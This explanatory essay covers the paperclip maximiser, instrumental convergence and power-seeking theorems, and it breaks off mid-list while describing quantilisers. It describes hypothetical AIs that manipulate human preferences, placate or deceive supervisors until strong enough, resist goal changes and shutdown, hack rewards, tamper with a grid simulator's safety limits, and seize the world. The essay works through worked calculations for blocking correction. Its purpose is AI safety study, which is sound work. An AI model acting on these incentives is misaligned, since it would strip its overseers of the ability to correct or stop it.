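# How an optimiser with one narrow goal could shape human demand and suppress opposition

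## The paperclip maximiser and the ideas behind it

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as the standard example of an optimiser with one narrow goal, meaning a system that ranks actions only by their effect on a single quantity. People can affect the agent's goal because they buy paperclips or decline to, own the wire and the land, and can switch the machine off. The agent therefore has reasons to influence what people want and what they can do, even though it has no interest in people for their own sake.

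### The thought experiment

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) warned against assuming that a superintelligence would share human motives. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought such an intellect could serve humanity with no desire to rebel, but could equally pursue a single "completely arbitrary" aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every effort to change it. This could happen, he wrote, if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

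Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop technologies that include "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation". He wrote that an unrivalled superintelligence could kill the agents that stood in its way, persuade them to behave differently, or block their attempts to interfere.

Bostrom returned to the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. There the AI converts the Earth and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips, as quoted in *Bostrom's Basilisk*, published by the art organisation Rhizome. John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that Bostrom classes the case as "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent with a harmless-looking goal turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving it. Bostrom's other case is an AI that sets out to evaluate the Riemann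 hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the solar system into a computer. In an interview the same year, Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he gave two reasons why humans would matter to the paperclip AI. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. Bostrom uses the scenario to show the danger of building very capable machines without knowing how to give them acceptable goals, though he does not expect this exact scenario to happen.

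Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also has a claim to the idea. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, about an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden almost five months later, but he must have written it well before then, so the dates don't show who thought of it first. In the *Paperclip Maximizer* entry on LessWrong, the forum that made the example popular, editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky's post.

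The two men also drew different lessons. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal, which researchers now call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. To mark the difference, LessWrong renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, after tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. The distinction makes little difference to the people affected, because the finished agent has the same goal either way.

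Paperclips were chosen deliberately, because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little danger or emotional weight, unlike winning a war or curing cancer. A reader therefore cannot blame the bad outcome on a wicked purpose. The same entry points out that a noble purpose would not help much, because an optimiser that cared only about eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising everyone.

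### Goals, utility and decisions

An agent's *objective* is the quantity it tries to maximise, here the number of paperclips. A *final goal* is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For a paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the final goal, while money, wire and the goodwill of customers are instrumental. An early version of the LessWrong entry describes a maximiser of roughly human ability that collects paperclips, earns money to buy them, or starts to manufacture them. Because money is only a means to paperclips, this agent would spend all it had if that yielded one more.

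Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent needs a way to compare gambles. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes the agent's utility proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. The billionth paperclip therefore counts as much as the first, and the agent has no aversion to risk. If all the clips last equally long, it will give up a certain 1,000 paperclips for a one-in-ten chance of 20,000, because the gamble yields 2,000 on average. Yudkowsky adds that the agent need not calculate perfectly, as long as it prefers whichever of two actions it has evaluated is the one it expects to yield more paperclips.

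The usual model for choices that unfold over time is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given only the present state and the action. In a small paperclip factory, the state could be the number of machines, and the actions could be "make clips" and "build a machine". The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, such as the clips it made that day. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "build if there is only one machine, otherwise make clips". *Discounting* shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a paperclip tomorrow is worth nine tenths of a paperclip today. The best policy is the one with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

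A simple calculation shows how an instrumental goal arises in such a model. Suppose the agent has one machine that makes 100 clips a day, and it can give up the first day's output to build a second.

- Making clips from the start is worth 100 + 100γ + 100γ² + …, which comes to 100/(1 − γ).
- Building first yields nothing on day one and 200 clips a day from then on, which comes to 200γ/(1 − γ).

Building a second machine is better whenever γ is greater than one half, so the agent will build one unless it is very impatient, even though its reward counts only clips. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with quite different final goals would share many instrumental ones, and arguments for it generalise from cases like this.

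The last term is *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. A factory owner who wants useful paperclips might reward the agent for the reading on a counter. The agent can then earn the same reward by spinning the counter as by bending wire. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares it to teachers drilling pupils for an exam while neglecting their understanding.

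Proxies become more troubling when they measure human behaviour, because an agent can then raise its score by changing people. Danaher, writing for IEET, retells Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It could tell jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a grin would be more efficient. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the face, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. The same problem arises when an agent is scored on clicks or purchases.

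### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, is his answer to the common objection that a really intelligent machine would see how pointless paperclips are. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A search for good plans works equally well whether the plans are for curing disease, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making paperclips.

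The natural objection to this is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire true moral beliefs and be moved by them. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume, however, because a strong enough standing desire could outweigh the moral beliefs, or a machine could become very intelligent without acquiring them. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

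Much therefore depends on how we define intelligence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophy blog's introduction to the book, says we have no guarantee that intelligence brings benevolence *if* we understand intelligence as sophisticated means-end reasoning. Someone can reserve the word for agents with sensible ends, but the practical worry is about a system that plans extremely well for a bad end, whatever we call it.

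Bostrom presents the thesis only as a claim about what is logically possible. He notes that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose, or one that respects human beings. He also allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He thinks a superintelligence's behaviour would still be partly predictable, since its designers' aims and its own instrumental reasons both give clues. He does say that simple goals like making paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a forecast about engineering and needs separate support.

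Critics have mostly argued that a paperclip maximiser is unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites several, including the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who find it hard to see the single-minded pursuit of paperclips as a sign of intelligence. It also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximising one of them. If capable systems work in Ashby's way, the paperclip maximiser is a poor model of them. This would not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it would remove much of the reason to worry about this particular agent.

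The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different complaint, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book. He thinks people who fear AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom would agree with the second remark, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. They disagree about whether an agent needs a taste for domination in order to dominate, since Bostrom thinks the desire to make paperclips could be reason enough.

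### A game in four activities

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. Lantz had come across the thought experiment on LessWrong. About 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days. The game is fiction, and a human chooses from the actions its designer provides, so it is not evidence of what a real AI would do. But Lantz had to fill in the steps between an ordinary business and the end of the world, and his steps separate activities that the thought experiment treats as one.

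At the start of the game, the player clicks to make one paperclip at a time, sells the clips at a chosen price, and spends the revenue on wire and on machines called autoclippers. The machines raise output and bring the price down. HackerNoon's *How AI Could Destroy the Universe with Paperclips* estimates that a player can pass 1,000 clips in under three minutes. At this stage the AI doesn't try to change what people want. It can attract buyers by lowering the price, but they can still refuse.

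Marketing changes what people want. The player pays for campaigns that raise public demand, so people buy more paperclips at the same price. Advertising can be innocent, since a buyer may be glad to learn that a product exists. It becomes *preference manipulation* when the agent changes what people want to serve its own objective, in ways they would not endorse. Money remains a means to making more paperclips. The AI soon earns more from the stock market than from its customers and buys out its competitors, but Rhizome notes that players have to train themselves to maximise paperclips rather than wealth.

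The AI also has human supervisors, who could presumably stop it, and it works to keep them content. It earns their trust with discoveries that people badly want, including a cure for cancer, and later placates them with cash gifts of hundreds of millions. This is a mild way of blocking correction, because the supervisors keep their authority but no longer want to use it. The cure is real and helps patients, so a supervisor who sees only the cure cannot tell an AI that cares about patients from one that is stalling. Bostrom makes the same point in his 2014 book, in a passage that Danaher quotes for IEET. An AI might find out what its programmers meant so that it can pretend to care, until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher warns that this reasoning has "significant epistemic costs". If we should expect good behaviour from both kinds of AI, then observing it tells us little about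 which kind we have.

Finally, the AI seizes resources. It releases a fleet of HypnoDrones, which the game introduces as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". They advertise by a method that Lantz never explains, and they bring the whole world under the AI's control. The takeover thus takes the form of a marketing campaign, in which the same device changes what people want and removes their power to object. Yudkowsky thought the game's basic picture of superintelligence was probably correct, and he singled out how the AI builds the drones but doesn't release them until it is ready. After their release, the AI no longer needs anyone's consent. Its machines harvest the Earth's matter, make wire and turn the wire into clips, and self-replicating probes continue the work in space. Some of the probes drift from the original goal and become enemies. The game can end with all the matter in the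 universe converted into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, briefly tells a similar story. The machine collects paperclips, makes itself smarter, and then does whatever works, including buying clips, stealing them and perhaps turning the Earth into a factory. In both stories the agent's goal stays the same while its abilities grow. The order of the steps is not fixed, though. A weak agent might never get beyond selling, and one that was strong from the start might have no reason to open a shop.

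## Why different goals lead to the same intermediate steps

Lantz decided which steps the AI in *Universal Paperclips* could take. The claim that a real optimiser would take similar steps rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the informal argument for this thesis in 2008, as did Bostrom in 2012. Others have since tried to prove parts of the thesis, and philosophers dispute how much the proofs establish.

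### The informal argument

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. He predicted that advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one prevents trouble that would interfere with most other aims. A paperclip maximiser could likewise protect itself without anything like a fear of death.

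The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on the future, and it picks the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Certain things, such as staying in operation, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent recognises this.
4. Going after those things usually costs the agent less, measured by its own goal, than they bring in.

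If all four premises hold, agents with quite different goals will probably pursue the same things. Bostrom states the second premise and draws the conclusion almost directly from it, leaving the fourth largely unstated. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this gap. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

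The second premise needs a separate defence for each item on the list. Self-preservation is the simplest case, because an agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, even if it doesn't value its own existence. However, software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine. Bostrom thinks that for such an agent, preserving its goal matters more than preserving the machine it runs on.

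An agent that aims to maximise paperclips expects there to be fewer of them if its goal changes to staples, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro adds that it would guard the system that measures its success. This is the opposite of reward hacking, because an agent that values actual clips gains nothing from a counter that goes up without them. Bostrom lists exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. A paperclip maximiser that nobody trusts might miss out on good deals, and it could gain by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal in a way that its partners could verify. It might also discard a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

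Better cognition helps because better predictions lead to better choices. In the standard model, free information never has negative value, since the agent can always ignore it. In practice, gathering information takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little information of its own. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that economises on cognition. Its larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.

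Bostrom treats technology and resources as separate items, but the reasoning is similar because both let an agent that builds things build more of them. He thinks it would be a mistake to expect a superintelligence to stop accumulating resources at some point, as people often do. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and launching a single self-replicating probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. A weak agent, however, may find that investing in more resources isn't worthwhile, or that competitors already own whatever is within reach.

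### Influence over people

When people control something the agent needs, the goals on Bostrom's list give it a reason to influence them, though the list does not include influence over people.

| Instrumental goal | What people control | What influence could secure |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The power supply and the off switch | Operators who see no reason to use the switch |
| Keeping the goal | The agent's code and training | Overseers who leave the goal alone |
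| Better cognition | Computers, data and expertise | Permission and money for upgrades |
| Technology and resources | Wire, land, credit and purchases | Willing buyers, lenders and suppliers |

An agent can use an ordinary expected-utility calculation to decide whether influence is worth the resources it requires. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a factory's operators will close it before it starts, and that it will otherwise make a million paperclips. A public-relations campaign would cut that chance to 2 per cent but use up resources worth 20,000 paperclips. The campaign would save 80,000 paperclips on average, for a net gain of 60,000. An agent that makes staples or calculates digits of pi would reach the same decision if its operators posed the same risk.

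The calculation also does not determine what kind of influence the agent would use. Running a clean factory and answering questions honestly might reassure the operators just as well as deceiving them, and take fewer resources. Bostrom accepts that people could set up a situation in which promoting human welfare is the agent's best means to its goal. He warns against relying on this, because an agent that came to expect more from destroying humanity than from cooperating would change its behaviour at once. The agent could also deal with people in ways other than influence, and which way takes the fewest resources depends on its circumstances.

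### Power as average attainable value

The informal argument covers "a wide range of final goals" without measuring how wide that range is. In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built one of the first mathematical models of the argument. Their agent divides its resources among separate regions of its world, and its actions in one period determine the resources available to it in the next. The agent can gain by taking resources from a region whose condition it does not value. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers the result valuable but narrow, because it depends on particular rules for how regions change and how resources grow.

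Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a more general treatment. They take a Markov decision process and leave out the reward, so that the states, actions and transition probabilities describe a world in which an agent could have any goal. A goal R then assigns a reward to every state. Let V*(s) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can obtain from state s under that goal. The power of the state is, roughly, the average of V*(s) over possible goals:

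POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent can move to a state with reward m and stay there forever. Its future rewards add up to γm + γ²m + … = γm/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives m. Power is therefore the reward per step that an agent could secure on average if someone picked its goal at random.

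If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent can reach only one outcome has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. With two reachable outcomes, the agent can choose the better of two draws, so the state's power rises to 2/3. With three, it is 3/4.

### One outcome against three

Suppose a machine can either stop and end up switched off, or continue and settle permanently into making clips, staples or pins. Its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it ends up in. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

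The machine should stop only if "off" has the highest reward of the four outcomes. By symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so stopping is best for a quarter of goals and continuing is best for three quarters. Any continuous distribution gives the same answer, not just a uniform one.

A second way of counting leads towards the general theorem. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and "off" comes first in six of them. Swapping the rewards of "off" and "clips" in any of these six rankings produces one that favours continuing, as does swapping "off" with "staples" or "pins". Each ranking that favours stopping therefore has three counterparts that favour continuing, which accounts for the other 18.

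More goals have their best outcome under the option that leaves more outcomes available. This does not depend on the machine liking power or disliking being off.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues extend the swapping argument to worlds in which the agent keeps moving. They describe an option by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Their symmetry condition is that state A contains a copy of the options at state B, meaning that after swapping the labels of certain pairs of states, every option at B matches one at A. State A may also have other options.

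They also define "most goals" exactly. Shuffling a goal's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a family of goals. A is more valuable than B for most goals if, in every such family, at least as many goals make A more valuable than B as make B more valuable than A. The proof pairs goals off. If a goal makes B more valuable, applying the swap to its rewards produces a goal that makes A more valuable, so the goals that favour B can never outnumber those that favour A.

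Three results follow:

- If A contains a copy of B's options, A has at least as much power as B for most goals, whatever the discount rate.
- If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of what another action leads to, the first is optimal for at least as many goals. The agent must be unable to reach the two regions in any other way.
- If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the symmetry need only cover the states or cycles in which it could end up. Many more environments meet this condition.

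The last result applies most directly to switching a machine off. An agent that is switched off stays in that one state, while an agent that stays on can usually reach several others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If we keep the game's rules but replace its score with another reward function, staying alive is still optimal for most of the possible functions, even though few of them resemble the real score.

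Optimal agents don't necessarily seek power, as Turner and colleagues show with an example. One path leads to a state from which the agent can reach three outcomes. A second path leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those outcomes, but more directly. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first state has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. The second path is still optimal for two thirds of goals, because it is the more direct route to the best outcome for those goals.

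The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in a finite, fully observable world. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

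### From most goals to paperclips

Three quarters of goals favour continuing in the example above, but a paperclip maximiser has only one goal. If we know what it is, we can compare the outcomes directly. Suppose the clip factory would produce a million clips and the other three outcomes none. The machine continues, as it would under most goals. Now suppose that switching it off would let the owner install a newer machine that makes two million. The paperclip maximiser should then stop, because its goal is to have as many clips as possible, no matter who makes them. Each choice still leads to the same number of outcomes as before, but switching off now leads to the one with the most clips.

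For an agent with a known goal, instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about the situations it is likely to meet. A paperclip maximiser will usually produce more clips by staying in operation, since few people would replace it with one that makes even more. That judgement depends on facts about the world, not on counting reward functions. The theorems matter when we don't know the goal, and then we have to ask whether the real goal resembles a random draw.

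David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little about the machine we would get from the share of shuffled goals that favour an action. A shuffled goal is made by swapping the values assigned to different options. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a goal that favours robbery, but he was never at much risk of having it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of shuffled goals that favour crime, but would do little to make him a criminal. He expects training to shape an intelligent machine's values in a similar way.

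Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that the members of a shuffled family are therefore not equally likely. They reply that it may be hard to find a member that creates no bad incentives. Tarsney adds that the worry doesn't require a high probability, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He takes no position on whether training will produce safe values. Thorstad's objection concerns how likely we are to build something like a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't settle what such a machine would do once it existed.

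Thorstad's other main example challenges the use of state counts to predict behaviour. It replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals. If real agents would behave like this, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would treat all the dream states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about the off state.

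The second alternative is surely right for a paperclip maximiser. Neither the off state nor any state in Dreamland contains new clips, so the agent would avoid both.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow also asks what we can predict about an agent whose desires we don't know. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires about how the world might go, including desires about her own actions. If two actions have different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has three actions to choose from, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

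He does find that, under suitable assumptions about the sampling, Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance or allow more choices later. In many simple cases she also leans towards keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia cannot foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

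A preference for more choices can also conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans begins with the safe option, and the rest begin with pulling the trigger, so if she commits to a plan in advance, she will probably play.

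Gallow gets these results because Sia can have desires about anything, including the steps she takes. She might want to calculate pi and also dislike stopping to gather resources. Tarsney's agents value only the final outcome, and he finds more support for the idea that different goals lead to the same steps. In his framework, each plan gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position widens the range in every direction, virtually every agent will choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

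Survival fits this definition fairly well, since an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and leave the probability of each outcome roughly what it would have been had it died. Free information and all-purpose resources such as money also fit, though this requires more idealised assumptions. A paperclip maximiser belongs in Tarsney's framework rather than Gallow's, because by definition it has no preference about how the clips are produced.

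Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Take ten possible outcomes and two positions:

- Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely.
- Position Y lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that is content with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from position X and 11/12 from position Y, so it chooses X. An agent that wants exactly one outcome gets 1/9 from X and 1/4 from Y, so it chooses Y. Which position gives an agent more useful power depends on how easy it is to please. A paperclip maximiser is very hard to please, because almost every ordinary future scores close to zero compared with a universe made of paperclips. So it would tend to prefer whatever raises the chance of the few extreme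 outcomes.

The difficulty lessens for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent would have to give up a great deal to get it or its prospects are already good. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

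One person's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. He describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. Once people want different things and refuse to defer, power depends at least partly on who can block whom. An agent that made people more deferential would increase its own power without taking anything from them by force, and if it remained unwilling to defer, their influence over the outcome would shrink.

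### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Gallow's results give some support to goal preservation, the intermediate step that most directly affects whether people can correct a machine. He imagines that Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, and that she can first let someone change her desires in a way that guarantees she picks *a*. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever she prefers. She therefore compares getting *a* with changed desires to the better of getting *a* or *b* with her desires unchanged. If the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the first is the highest a third of the time, so she keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

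Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it isn't a failure of this kind. A paperclip maximiser that turned into a staple maximiser overnight would not be instrumentally irrational if it ignored paperclips in the morning.

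Expected-utility maximisation gives an agent a reason to resist a change of goal, even if the idea of taking means to ends does not by itself forbid one, because the agent still has its old goal when it decides whether to allow the change. Suppose an agent that maximises expected paperclips expects to make 100 clips a day for the next 30 days, and engineers propose to give it a different goal after the first day. Blocking them leads to 3,000 clips and letting them proceed leads to 100, so the agent will block them if doing so reduces its output by fewer than 2,900 clips.

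The timing argument is stronger against the idea that rationality alone requires any intelligent agent to keep its goals. It may also apply to agents that drift from one goal to another without choosing to. Even a strict maximiser will sometimes want to change its goal, as an example from Gallow shows. Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the right button would give her that same goal, while pressing the left one would make her want to press only the right. She therefore serves her goal best by pressing the left button, even though doing so changes it.

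### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad's broadest objection is about how much power agents would pursue. He distinguishes three claims that people discussing the thesis often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the theorems do not support the third claim. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain how a dangerous agent might persist, but it would not show that the agent was dangerous to begin with.

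He also doubts that advanced systems would take a crude instruction literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. What a model writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, and GPT-4o is now an old system. But the exchange does show that a model can respond to an instruction by applying values the instruction doesn't mention.

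Thorstad is reluctant to rob the bank because of other things he cares about, but the thought experiment stipulates that a paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips. It may still leave the bank alone because getting past the guards would take too many resources, because a robbery would frighten off customers, or because it can earn the money with less effort. These reasons depend on its circumstances and weaken as it grows stronger.

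## Whether a limited goal would behave differently

A paperclip maximiser never has enough paperclips, and Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that asking for a fixed number would not solve the problem. An agent told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain that it had finished, because it might have miscounted or its memory of making them might be false. It could always become a little more certain, so it would keep building equipment to check.

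### The price of certainty

The economist Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that the wording of the goal affects how the agent uses its resources. If the goal is at least a million clips, the agent makes extra ones as insurance. If the goal is exactly a million, extra clips would spoil the result, so the agent builds "computronium", a generic name for computing material, to improve its count. Choosing a smaller number doesn't prevent this, and *Superintelligence 12* makes the same argument for ten paperclips.

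Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if exactly a million clips exist and 0 otherwise. After its first count, it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error. Each further check uses some equipment and cuts the remaining chance of error to a tenth of what it was. Check number n then raises expected utility by

9 × 10^−(n+3)

The first check adds 0.0009, the second 0.00009, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. Because the utility function gives no weight to the equipment, even the hundredth check is better than stopping.

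Suppose that each check reduces utility by 0.000001 units. The first three checks are still worthwhile, but the fourth would add only 0.0000009 units, so the agent stops with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that using resources doesn't reduce the agent's utility. People stop counting because they have other things to do, but this agent has no other aims.

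A deadline would also help. If the goal is to have a million clips at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change the result, but until then it still has a reason to use everything it can get.

A limited goal can make an agent more willing to spend resources on influencing people, because the goal leaves some resources free. Suppose the earlier factory could make five million clips, and a public-relations campaign would cut its risk of closure from 10 to 2 per cent. A paperclip maximiser would spend at most 400,000 clips' worth of resources on the campaign, because it could otherwise turn those resources into clips. An agent whose goal is only one million clips could spend ten times as much and still have enough left to reach its target.

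### Ceilings, thresholds and good-enough plans

A *bounded utility function* puts a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth. For example, an agent could value n paperclips at n/(n + 1,000), which gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it. The maximiser described earlier gave up a guaranteed 1,000 clips for a one-in-ten chance of 20,000. The bounded agent would keep the 1,000 clips, which are worth 0.5 to it, because the gamble is worth only about 0.095.

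Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, it might prefer a modest payment to a rebellion that would probably fail, so people could often pay it not to rebel. But it would still prefer more resources to fewer, so even a small gain would be enough reason to take over if it could do so without risk.

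A ceiling also doesn't correct a goal that leaves something out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a fixed proxy objective, whether bounded or not, will fall below a safety threshold that an untrained agent would meet. Designers can prevent this only by putting an impractical amount of information about their preferences into the proxy. In one example, an agent that runs an electricity grid has to keep outages low and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout. A goal of "no more than ten outages" would give the agent the same incentive. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value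 of another. Real preferences have more of a pattern, so designers might need less information than the theorem implies.

A second design sets a threshold for an acceptable result. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents this with a utility of 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then the probability of passing the threshold, so an agent that maximises it is maximising its probability of success, like the agent that keeps counting its million clips.

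A *satisficer*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any plan that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that Simon meant behaviour organised around an aspiration level rather than an optimum, so an agent behaves differently once it reaches an acceptable range. A satisficer that needs only a 99 per cent chance of having made a million clips can stop after the first count, but an aspiration level of complete certainty would bring back the endless checking. In the same paper's simple model of trial-and-error learning, exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is too high.

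Even with a sensible threshold, the rule does not determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses. The satisficer could choose to turn the Earth into computers, since that also gives it more than a 99 per cent chance of success. It might even build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to pass the threshold.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

Some researchers have designed objectives that remove the incentive to influence preferences, or utility functions that accept correction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead proposed a rule that limits how hard an agent optimises. Her *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of satisficing, works as follows:

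1. Start with a trusted *base distribution* D, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
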